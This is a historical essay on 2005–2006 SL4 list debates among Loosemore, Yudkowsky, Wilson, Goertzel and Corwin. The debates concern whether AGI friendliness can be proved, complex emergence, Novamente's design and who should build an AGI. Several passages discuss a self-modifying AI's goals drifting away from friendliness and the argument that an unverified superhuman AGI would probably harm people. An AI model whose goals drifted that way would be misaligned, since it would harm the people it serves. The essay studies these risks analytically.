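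The comparison with Copernicus helps Loosemore less than he supposed. Copernicus published an alternative that other astronomers could calculate with, whereas Loosemore was withholding his. Specific observations also did later count against Ptolemy, as when Galileo saw Venus go through a full set of phases in 1610, which was impossible under Ptolemy's arrangement of the planets. Yudkowsky's demand was a reasonable way to decide whether a field deserved his time, but it did not answer the warning about Bayesian parts, which could be correct even if complexity theory had never predicted anything about minds.

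### What each argument can support

Loosemore was right that some questions about simple rules have no general answer. Mathematicians have proved that no procedure can determine, for every starting pattern in the Game of Life, whether the pattern will eventually die out. But they can still prove particular properties. For example, a square of four live cells on an otherwise empty grid never changes. Each live cell has exactly three live neighbors, so it survives, and no dead cell has more than two, so none comes alive.

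Some properties hold for every pattern in Conway's Game of Life, however unpredictable. A dead cell comes alive only if it touches live ones, so a pattern can spread by at most one cell per step in each direction. A pattern that starts inside a square n cells wide must therefore fit inside a square n + 2t cells wide after t steps. This can be proved without cataloging gliders and guns. Yudkowsky's invariant was also a single property, and he could choose a design with the proof in mind. To refute him, Loosemore would have to show that no working AGI has a provable property of the right kind, which is a much stronger claim than that most complex systems are hard to analyze.

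But friendliness is harder to prove than these properties. The proof about the square assumes an otherwise empty grid, and a passing glider can destroy the square. A proof that an AI will have good effects on people needs assumptions about those people and their world, and nobody has an exact set of rules for either. Programmers could more easily prove a limit on the machine's outputs, such as the maximum current it sends to a motor, but a machine can stay within that limit and still do harm.

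Yudkowsky's side also had a gap. A theorem about an ideal reasoner does not show that anyone can build one, and an approximation may lose the property in the theorem. A reasoner needs 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 probabilities, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, to describe every possible dependence among 100 yes-or-no facts. A real machine must take shortcuts, which may interact in ways that the ideal theory does not cover.

A standard Bayesian algorithm, belief propagation, illustrates both sides of the dispute. Each unit in a network stands for one uncertain fact and passes messages about probabilities to its neighbors. If the network has no loops, these local messages give the exact Bayesian answer for the whole network, so Bayesian parts can make a Bayesian whole, and not just by chance. Loops may cause the messages to settle on wrong answers or never settle. Loosemore would have objected that even in the successful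 case, somebody has already done the hard part by choosing the facts and drawing the network. He wanted to see a system form new, abstract concepts from experience.

His evidence that such a system must be Complex was a trend he reported without figures or named studies. Parts of the field he relied on have also drawn criticism. *The Edge of Chaos*, an online note last updated in 2025, calls the idea that complex systems tend to sit on the border between order and chaos "ill-defined" and says the usual evolutionary argument for it rests on a big mistake. Loosemore did not need the whole idea, since he thought most adaptive systems ended up chaotic or dead, but he did need some reason to think that the successful ones would all resist analysis.

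Loosemore came close to conceding this. *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (Loosemore, 2006) reprinted the argument with a postscript, in which he said there were "overwhelming indications" that a full Bayesian AGI would be complex, but that he was not claiming it *must* be. He allowed that these indications might turn out to be wrong, which he would find extraordinarily interesting. His September 2005 message already contained an "if" at the same point. His conclusion that guarantees were impossible therefore depended on such an AGI being complex, and in 2005 no one had an AGI on which to check this.

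The two men also disagreed about whether AI researchers had to understand a system before building it. Yudkowsky accepted that people sometimes build technology without understanding it. He had once favored blind exploration, but had given it up because he wanted Friendly AI and not just AI. He now intended to understand exactly what he was doing before he did it. Loosemore thought this was the wrong order, because nobody could understand a Complex System before building it and watching it run.

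### Loosemore's Proposal

In October Loosemore finally described his alternative in a post called "Loosemore's Proposal". Michael Wilson's two replies of October 24 quote much of it. Loosemore wrote that proofs were for mathematicians. He compared asking for a proof about an AGI's behavior to asking for a proof that no tree could naturally evolve a red smiley face on every leaf.

Loosemore wanted to build a software toolkit for quickly building and comparing many cognitive systems. In a week, a researcher who was not an expert programmer would produce 100 designs with different local mechanisms, feed them all the same data from an environment, and examine their internal dynamics side by side. The next week, the researcher would start on another 100. The toolkit would also accept logic-based designs, and he thought their builders would be embarrassed into showing how their mechanisms coped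 with real senses and movement.

Loosemore planned to study safety in the same way. His systems would have a motivational and emotional part, separate from their immediate goals, as in the seed AI he had described in August. Researchers would put different motivational systems into small minds and let the minds interact in simple virtual worlds. They would observe whether the minds cooperated, how they responded to threats and whether they showed signs of breaking down. Researchers might also track the minds' "thoughts" to see how motives affected their view of the world.

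Wilson thought that little of this was new, since researchers had been experimenting with mixtures of local mechanisms for at least two decades. His examples included John Holland's classifier systems, in which simple rules compete and evolve. He said that Loosemore was attacking an outdated kind of logic-based AI that hardly anyone on the list defended. If the toolkit was general enough to build anything, he argued, it was only another programming language for AI and had the same basic problems as Flare, the language SIAI had shelved.

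He also replied to the remark about proofs, writing that formally verifiable AGIs would resemble ordinary software more than living things and would make better use of computers, which are designed to run software. This was a reason to prefer verifiable designs, but it did not show that any of them could be generally intelligent.

In his second message Wilson questioned the rate of 100 designs a week. People can invent and enter new designs only so fast, so the 100 would have to be either very simple or very similar. The researcher would then be searching the possibilities coarsely, or else moving very slowly through an enormous number of them. For illustration (the numbers are not Wilson's), a design with just 20 independent yes-or-no choices has 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations, and trying them all at 100 a week would take some 200 years. A good researcher would therefore need some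 guide to the promising ones, and Wilson said it was unclear to him how Loosemore meant to direct the search. Ready-made modules would help only by moving the hard work into building the modules.

Loosemore had challenged Wilson to name one case in which anyone had systematically varied the local mechanisms of complete AGI systems in search of stability. Wilson offered Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that could modify its own rules. Lenat had tried hundreds of handmade heuristics, or rules of thumb, and many structural features, while the program explored its own variations under his guidance. Eurisko is a good precedent for searching by trial and error, but it does not quite meet the challenge because it was not a complete AGI. Wilson pointed out that nothing could meet it, because nobody had built a complete AGI. He added that he had explored a fairly diverse range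 of basic architectures himself, including a problem solver based on enhanced genetic algorithms.

Wilson found the experiments on motivation more reasonable, and compared them to work that Goertzel had long favored. But he called them "ridiculously unsafe" and too optimistic. He wrote that designing a stable friendly motivational system by trial and error would "probably get everyone killed". He considered human-like minds a bad starting point, citing psychological research on human biases.

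The danger seems exaggerated for small systems in simple virtual worlds. The better objection is that such tests could show very little about a powerful AI. If all 100 systems in a week's batch behaved well and counted as independent trials of one kind of design, the researcher could be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate was below about 3 percent (solving (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.03). Lowering that bound to one in a hundred million would take about 300 million trials without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to systems and situations like those tested, so it would not cover an AI that had redesigned itself.

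Loosemore retorted that SIAI had no workable theory of Friendly AI either, only armchair speculation. Wilson admitted that he had no such theory and was not working on one, but said that formal theories take years of work on simpler precursors and that he could see SIAI making steady progress on these.

### The ban

On August 26, 2006, Loosemore posted the second part of his collected writings, which combined his two messages from September 2005. Yudkowsky banned him from SL4 that year, probably around the end of August, and forbade further discussion of him on the list.

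In 2012 Loosemore, by then teaching mathematics and physics at Wells College in New York State, wrote on Less Wrong that he had tried to raise technical concerns in 2005 and 2006. He said he was met with a series of attacks that ended in a "tirade of slanderous denunciations" from Yudkowsky and then the ban. He believed that Yudkowsky had acted to stop him after Loosemore proposed that an outside expert settle their dispute. He called the institute's supporters a "cult-like community" that suppressed dissent.

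According to a reader who summarized the exchange in 2012, Yudkowsky's stated reasons for the ban were that Loosemore had made a scientific error and was incompetent and dishonest. Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running the institute, repeated the charge of dishonesty, which Loosemore denied. The same reader thought that calling for an outside judge in a scientific argument was obnoxious, but that nothing on either side justified a ban, especially one imposed by Loosemore's main opponent.

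Another person who had seen many of the messages recalled that Loosemore disagreed often and undiplomatically, but was obviously not the "stupid troll" that Yudkowsky took him for. The same person said that traffic on SL4 fell for months afterward and that many members moved to a new list Goertzel had started. The decline is some evidence that members disapproved, although people also leave lists because they dislike quarrels.

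Loosemore later pointed to two published versions of his argument, a 2007 paper in a volume that Goertzel co-edited and a 2011 chapter called "The Complex Cognitive Systems Manifesto". In 2012 he added that the institute's utility-driven designs would probably be too unstable to reach human-level intelligence, but that a different kind of motivational system *might* (his emphasis) be extremely stable and therefore safe.

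### The dispute and present AI systems

The leading AI systems of 2026 are large neural networks, which neither side had proposed. Wilson had mentioned "connectionist" systems, an older name for neural networks, only as an approach that researchers had tried thousands of times without success. Developers choose a network's general structure and a numerical measure of error, and a training algorithm then adjusts billions of numbers in the network to reduce the error. For language models, the measure in the main stage of training is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word or word fragment that actually came next. This measures success without specifying how the network should achieve it, much as Yudkowsky said a measure of lift does for an airplane.

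The resulting abilities are closer to what Loosemore expected. Developers know the rule for every unit in the network but cannot work out from those rules what the whole network will do, so they find out largely by building and testing it. They have not followed Yudkowsky's resolution to understand a system before making it.

The finished networks have also been hard to explain. Researchers have worked out how some parts operate, but nobody has a complete account of how a leading model produces its answers. Such an account may still be possible, and another kind of AI might allow a proof. Developers now judge a model's safety mainly by testing and monitoring it, which gives them evidence more like Loosemore's "other indications" than Yudkowsky's proof.

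## Wilson, Goertzel and Corwin on how to design an AGI

While Loosemore was describing a toolkit he hoped to build, Ben Goertzel already had a partly working system, Novamente. He and his colleagues had started it after working from 1998 to 2001 on Webmind, which Goertzel thought had become too large and complex to maintain. *The Novamente Artificial Intelligence Engine* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007), a chapter that covers the project up to 2004, describes Novamente as "completely designed and partially implemented". In September 2005 Michael Wilson argued for a much more restrictive design, and Justin Corwin disputed Wilson's view of who could produce one.

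### Novamente in 2005

Novamente kept its knowledge in a network of nodes and links. A node could stand for a concept, a number, a perception or a procedure. A link could record that one thing is a kind of another, or that two things had tended to be useful at the same time. In the slightly later paper *Virtual Easter Egg Hunting*, Goertzel explained that each node or link carried a probability, a weight of evidence, and ratings of its short-term and long-term importance.

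The weight of evidence lets a system tell a hunch from a well-supported belief. Wang, in a neighboring chapter of the book with the Novamente account, gives formulas for a similar pair of numbers in a separate AI system, NARS. If w⁺ of w pieces of evidence favor a statement, then

frequency = w⁺ / w and confidence = w / (w + 1).

If nine out of ten observed ravens are black, the statement "ravens are black" has a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.91. With 900 out of 1,000, the frequency is the same, but the confidence rises to 0.999.

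Several processes worked on the network at once. One was probabilistic term logic (PTL), which drew uncertain conclusions from the system's knowledge. In *Post-Embodied AI*, Goertzel (2004) gave the example of telling Novamente that Ben had just given Izabela the red ball. To infer that Izabela now had the ball, the system needed a general rule about giving. Cyc, a large database of common sense written in formal logic, contained such a rule implicitly, but extracting it took a lot of inference. It was easier to tell Novamente the rule in plain English, because the system turned the rule and the statement about the ball into nodes and links of similar form.

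The other core method, the Bayesian Optimization Algorithm (BOA), searched for useful programs. It tests a population of candidates, builds a statistical model of what the better ones have in common, and uses the model to generate new candidates. Looks, Goertzel and Pennachin (2005) presented this work in *Learning Computer Programs with the Bayesian Optimization Algorithm*, a paper at a conference on evolutionary computation. A related method called MOSES later replaced BOA. *Virtual Easter Egg Hunting* also describes a process that looked for frequent or surprising patterns, and a simulated economy that allocated the system's attention among items.

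Because these processes shared one network, each could use the others' results. Goertzel expected the finished system to alternate between two kinds of thinking. In forward synthesis it would combine a few items into new ones, and in backward synthesis it would look for items that could have produced a given result. For example, a system looking for a hidden ball might reason backward from having the ball to the places where it could be, then forward to what it would find in each place. Goertzel thought the system's model of itself would emerge from this alternation.

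Much of this was still only a design. Customers used early versions to analyze genetic data and, in national security work, to interpret text. But in *Ben vs. the AI academics* (October 2004), Goertzel wrote that a colleague had programmed the language module by hand and would replace it during 2005 with one that learned. AGI-SIM, a simulated world where Novamente was to control a body, was also in progress. In the later paper, Goertzel reported that the system was learning to play fetch and tag in AGI-SIM, but that the full architecture remained unfinished.

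The biggest uncertainty was about learning. In December 2004, Goertzel (2004) wrote in *Artificial General Intelligence Research* that Novamente would almost surely need no other learning algorithm if a closer combination of BOA and PTL could learn programs in the form of trees with 500 to 1,000 nodes. A 501-node tree that splits in two at every branching point can have more than 10¹⁴⁶ shapes, not counting the choices of what goes at each node. The algorithm would have to find good programs while examining almost none of these possibilities. The team did not yet know whether it could, so "completely designed" was a generous description.

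Some readers of Goertzel's draft book complained that the design had too many parts to coordinate. He replied that he had found no simpler design that looked workable, and that the brain was complicated too. Others thought logic should emerge from simpler processes instead of being built in. Goertzel answered that PTL also operated below the level of explicit symbols, and that its built-in rules were comparable to the brain's built-in ways of strengthening connections.

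### Paying for it

Goertzel's message of December 2004 was partly an appeal for money. He complained that AGI work was moving far too slowly on the small income from consulting, and wrote, "This is not the right way to build a thinking machine." He wanted a small group of programmers and scientists working on AGI full-time. The project's nonprofit arm was trying to raise $80,000 so that by the end of 2005 Novamente could control a simulated body and talk with other agents in its world.

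The hand-coded language module is an example of what he was complaining about. The team built it because a commercial project needed it, knowing they would have to replace it. Goertzel conceded that the need for useful results keeps researchers from going far in a useless direction, and he and Pennachin had praised the commercial setting in their chapter for testing the system on real problems. But he did not expect commercial projects to add up to a general intelligence. In an undated interview with Nason, in *Ben Goertzel*, he described narrow AI and AGI as "qualitatively very different problems".

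A year later, in the December 8, 2005 blog post *A General Theory of the Development of Forms*, Goertzel (2005) called the high-level design basically complete. Six days earlier, he had written on the same blog that he still could not pay a small team to build it. Some potential investors had talked with him at length but made no serious offer. He suspected this was partly because they could not easily grasp the design.

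In that post he estimated that a small, brilliant team with a good design could reach AGI in three to eight years. In their chapter, he and Pennachin had allowed one to two years to finish the software, followed by a period of teaching. The estimates do not contradict each other because they cover different amounts of work, but nobody had completed a comparable project to base either on. Goertzel (2007) said that it is much easier to predict what will happen than when, and observed that Microsoft could not even schedule the next version of Windows.

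### Emergence and drifting goals

Goertzel expected general intelligence to emerge from the cooperation of Novamente's parts, so the September 2005 thread "Is complex emergence necessary for AGI?" concerned his own approach. Wilson's (2005) reply in that thread includes Goertzel's definition of unpredictable emergence. A behavior of a whole system is unpredictably emergent if people know that they could in principle predict it from the behavior of the parts, but doing so in practice is "extremely computationally difficult".

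This claim is milder than that of Loosemore, who doubted that any mathematics could derive such behavior. On Goertzel's definition, the obstacle is the amount of computation required. A hundred switches, each on or off, have 2¹⁰⁰ combined states. A computer can work out what follows from any one of them, but checking them all at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. Goertzel also distinguished emergence from randomness, since methods with or without random steps can produce emergence. Wilson agreed, but thought that random methods produced it more often in practice.

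Goertzel had explained in March 2002 why this mattered for safety. *Novamente goal system* (Goertzel, 2002) described a goal called MaximizeFriendliness, which programmers could make dominant by constantly feeding it activation and encouraging the system to treat other goals as subgoals of it. Goertzel doubted that the goal would stay dominant. If the AI made a small mistake while changing itself and became slightly worse at judging what was friendly, it would use the worse judgment to guide the next change.

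Goertzel thought that ordering the AI never to alter its concept of friendliness would not help much. Each concept in Novamente got its meaning from its links to many others, so the meaning of friendliness could change as those other concepts changed, even if the concept itself looked the same. He thought that regular contact with friendly people might keep the AI's idea of friendliness close to theirs, as it does among humans, but he did not guarantee it.

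Goertzel wrote that his team was very far from understanding Novamente's dynamics well enough to settle such questions. If predicting the dynamics from the parts is impractical, an obvious alternative is to run small versions and watch their goals. In October, Wilson (2005) recalled in *Loosemore's Proposal* that Goertzel had long favored such experiments. These experiments could reveal goal drift, but only in systems like those tested.

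### What Wilson wanted to guarantee

On September 20 Wilson set out his own position and, to a lesser extent, SIAI's, in twelve points. He wanted a guarantee that the AI's "optimisation targets", meaning the outcomes it works toward, would stay within certain bounds. This was a much weaker guarantee than his opponents assumed he wanted. He didn't think anyone needed to predict the AI's thoughts or individual actions, and he agreed that predicting much more than the targets would be impossible. He accepted any amount of emergence within those bounds, although he expected less of it than most people did.

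Wilson gave two reasons for the requirement. He said that analysis suggested an AI's goals would develop very unpredictably unless its designers tightly constrained them, and that people who feel sure something will work, but have no technical argument for it, are usually wrong. The first reason is much like Goertzel's worry about drift, but Goertzel doubted that anyone could hold the meaning of friendliness fixed. Wilson thought the problem was too important to give up on without trying very hard, and suspected that many people dismissed it so they could get on with the "fun stuff" of designing an AGI. If it proved impossible to solve, he would accept going ahead with the best available methods, or perhaps enhancing human intelligence first.

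Wilson also separated choosing a goal from verifying that an AI keeps it. Arguments over whether an AI should follow collective volition or promote pleasure were about what people wanted, and most of the theory of verification would apply whichever goal they chose. This distinction holds up well and corresponds to one already present in Yudkowsky's four research problems.

The restrictions on design were more controversial. Wilson wrote that a system had to be consistently rational, or "Bayesian from the ground up", to be compatible with the known approaches to strong verification, though it did not have to be driven by expected utility. This requirement ruled out, or made very hard to use, most of the powerful techniques he knew, including genetic algorithms, neural networks that change their own connections, and systems of many small interacting agents.

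Wilson objected that methods such as genetic algorithms do not reliably obey constraints or guarantee a minimum level of performance. A genetic algorithm makes random changes to a population of candidate programs, tests them, and breeds the next generation from those that score best. Because the score covers only the tested cases, a change that does harm on other inputs can survive. A program that takes a 32-bit number as input has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, so a million tests cover only about 0.02 percent of them. Wilson compared the difference between methods with and without such guarantees to the difference between "hard" real-time software, which must meet every deadline, and "soft" real-time software, which may occasionally miss one.

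Wilson's objection applied to Novamente, though he did not single it out. BOA replaces random breeding with a statistical model but still selects programs by how well they score. Wilson knew the appeal of such methods from his own experiments with genetic algorithms, and said the restrictions had at first seemed too severe to leave any practical design. He had since come to believe that all the techniques he had given up had acceptable or even superior replacements. He did not name the replacements, and said he would defend this belief only as personal opinion.

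Wilson also claimed that rational components in a rational framework always make a rational whole. Whether they do depends largely on the framework. Suppose two modules look at the same photograph and, starting from even odds, each reports an 80 percent chance that it shows a cat. A framework that wrongly treats the reports as independent evidence multiplies odds of 4 to 1 by 4 to 1 and gets 16 to 1, or 94 percent, when the correct answer is still 80 percent. Each module reasoned properly, so the framework has to keep track of where their evidence came from. Wilson may have intended his rules for combining components to do this, but he had no space to define "rational" and said only that he was working on a demonstration.

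He did not think his was the only way to build an AGI. If it were, he wrote, SIAI would "sleep a lot safer at night". With enough computing power, neuroscience or luck, someone might succeed by relying on emergence or copying the brain. He thought the belief that such an AGI would probably be unfriendly was strongly justified. His argument about unconstrained goals shows that nobody could count on it to be friendly. To conclude that it would probably be unfriendly, he also needed the premise that most of the goals it might end up with are bad for people, which he did not argue for in the message.

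Wilson labeled several other claims as opinion. He believed that any superhuman intelligence would eventually reorganize itself along rational lines, and that rational design was the better route to AGI even for someone who did not care about safety. He also had a low opinion of complexity theory, but admitted that he based this view on coverage in the science press and that evidence could easily change his mind.

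Wilson was unusually frank about SIAI for someone with a title there. He was "quite skeptical" of Yudkowsky's ideas about which goals to give an AI, but he supported the work on verification, which was valid as far as he could tell. He wished Yudkowsky would publish more, and said the same criticism applied to most people working on AGI, himself included. He wrote that verification was probably possible for a machine with unlimited computing power, but that neither Yudkowsky nor SIAI had done much on tractability, or whether a real computer could run such a design. Wilson was working on that himself and knew of nobody else who was.

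### One architect or a team

Wilson also thought that one person would probably have to design the first AGI. In a message to a smaller list, which Corwin quoted on SL4 on September 7, he wrote that AGI was very hard to understand and even harder to explain. He also wrote that it did not divide into modules that people could work on while knowing only how the other modules connected to theirs. He had tried designing one with other people and found that collaboration failed on anything nontrivial. He expected the first AGI to come from "one mad genius", perhaps with a team to carry out instructions and design the less central parts.

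Corwin called this a theory without evidence. He could think of nobody who had produced both the innovative theory and the complex final design of an important part of the modern world. He wrote that Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the two graduate students whose simple idea people might credit for Google, had not designed its computer clusters, its file system or MapReduce, the software that spread work across many machines. These systems let Google grow in ways its founders had not planned. Corwin thought several people had to do significant work on an AGI's core, though he did not want a huge research center.

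Google is an imperfect example, and Corwin admitted he chose it to suit his case. Page and Brin had a working search engine before other people built most of those systems, and Wilson had already allowed for a team of implementers. Corwin also conceded that an AI needs more central planning than most software. His better argument was that one person makes conceptual mistakes, gets stuck, or avoids the less interesting problems. Wilson's remark about unjustified confidence supports this, since a lone architect has nobody else who understands the design well enough to find errors.

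Goertzel's experience partly supports each of them. In December 2005 he wrote that nobody else, even on his own team, had appreciated most of the subtleties of Novamente. Wilson would have predicted this, but Goertzel still thought he needed a small team to finish the system.

### What came of the work

Wilson said in October that anything he could build in a couple of months was far simpler than an AGI. It is unclear whether he finished the demonstration he had mentioned in September, and no published account of it is known. His claim that tractable replacements existed therefore remained an opinion.

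Despite his disagreement with SIAI, Goertzel served as its Director of Research in 2008, while it was helping to fund OpenCog. LessWrong's *Ben Goertzel* states that he later became an adviser, and that he disagreed with SIAI about the need for Friendly AI.

Goertzel made the disagreement public on October 29, 2010, in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010). He complained that he had never seen a clear logical argument for the institute's central fear, so he assembled one. In his version, an advanced AGI built without a provably friendly design will probably improve itself very quickly. It will then probably become a superhuman mind that does not fit human values well enough to keep people happy, or even alive, because most possible minds do not. Wilson had needed that last premise about possible minds in 2005 but left it out. Goertzel thought the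 reasoning made sense for anyone who accepted the premises, but he did not accept them. He still regarded AGI as a possible risk to human survival.

In January 2012, Goertzel returned to the question of Bayesian design in a published exchange with Muehlhauser, the institute's head (Muehlhauser and Goertzel 2012, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*). Goertzel argued that the standard mathematical justifications of probability theory do not apply to minds with limited computing power. One of them, for example, requires a reasoner to reach the same estimate by every route to a conclusion, and a mind that cannot check all the routes cannot guarantee this. Muehlhauser replied that probability theory is an ideal that finite minds can approximate, and that he would build an AI out of such approximations. Goertzel used probability heavily in OpenCog, but as one method among several. His objection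 weakens the claim that every component of an AGI must be Bayesian, but it does not show that a mixture of methods would be safe.

A month later Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, judged it unlikely that any method could guarantee friendliness. They proposed ways to make it more likely, as an alternative to either holding back AGI or plunging ahead recklessly.

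Goertzel continued the OpenCog project long after this. His CV (Goertzel 2021) lists him as chairman of the OpenCog Foundation and chief executive of SingularityNET, another AI venture. In 2023 he and his colleagues described a successor, OpenCog Hyperon, based on similar principles but with most of the software rewritten.
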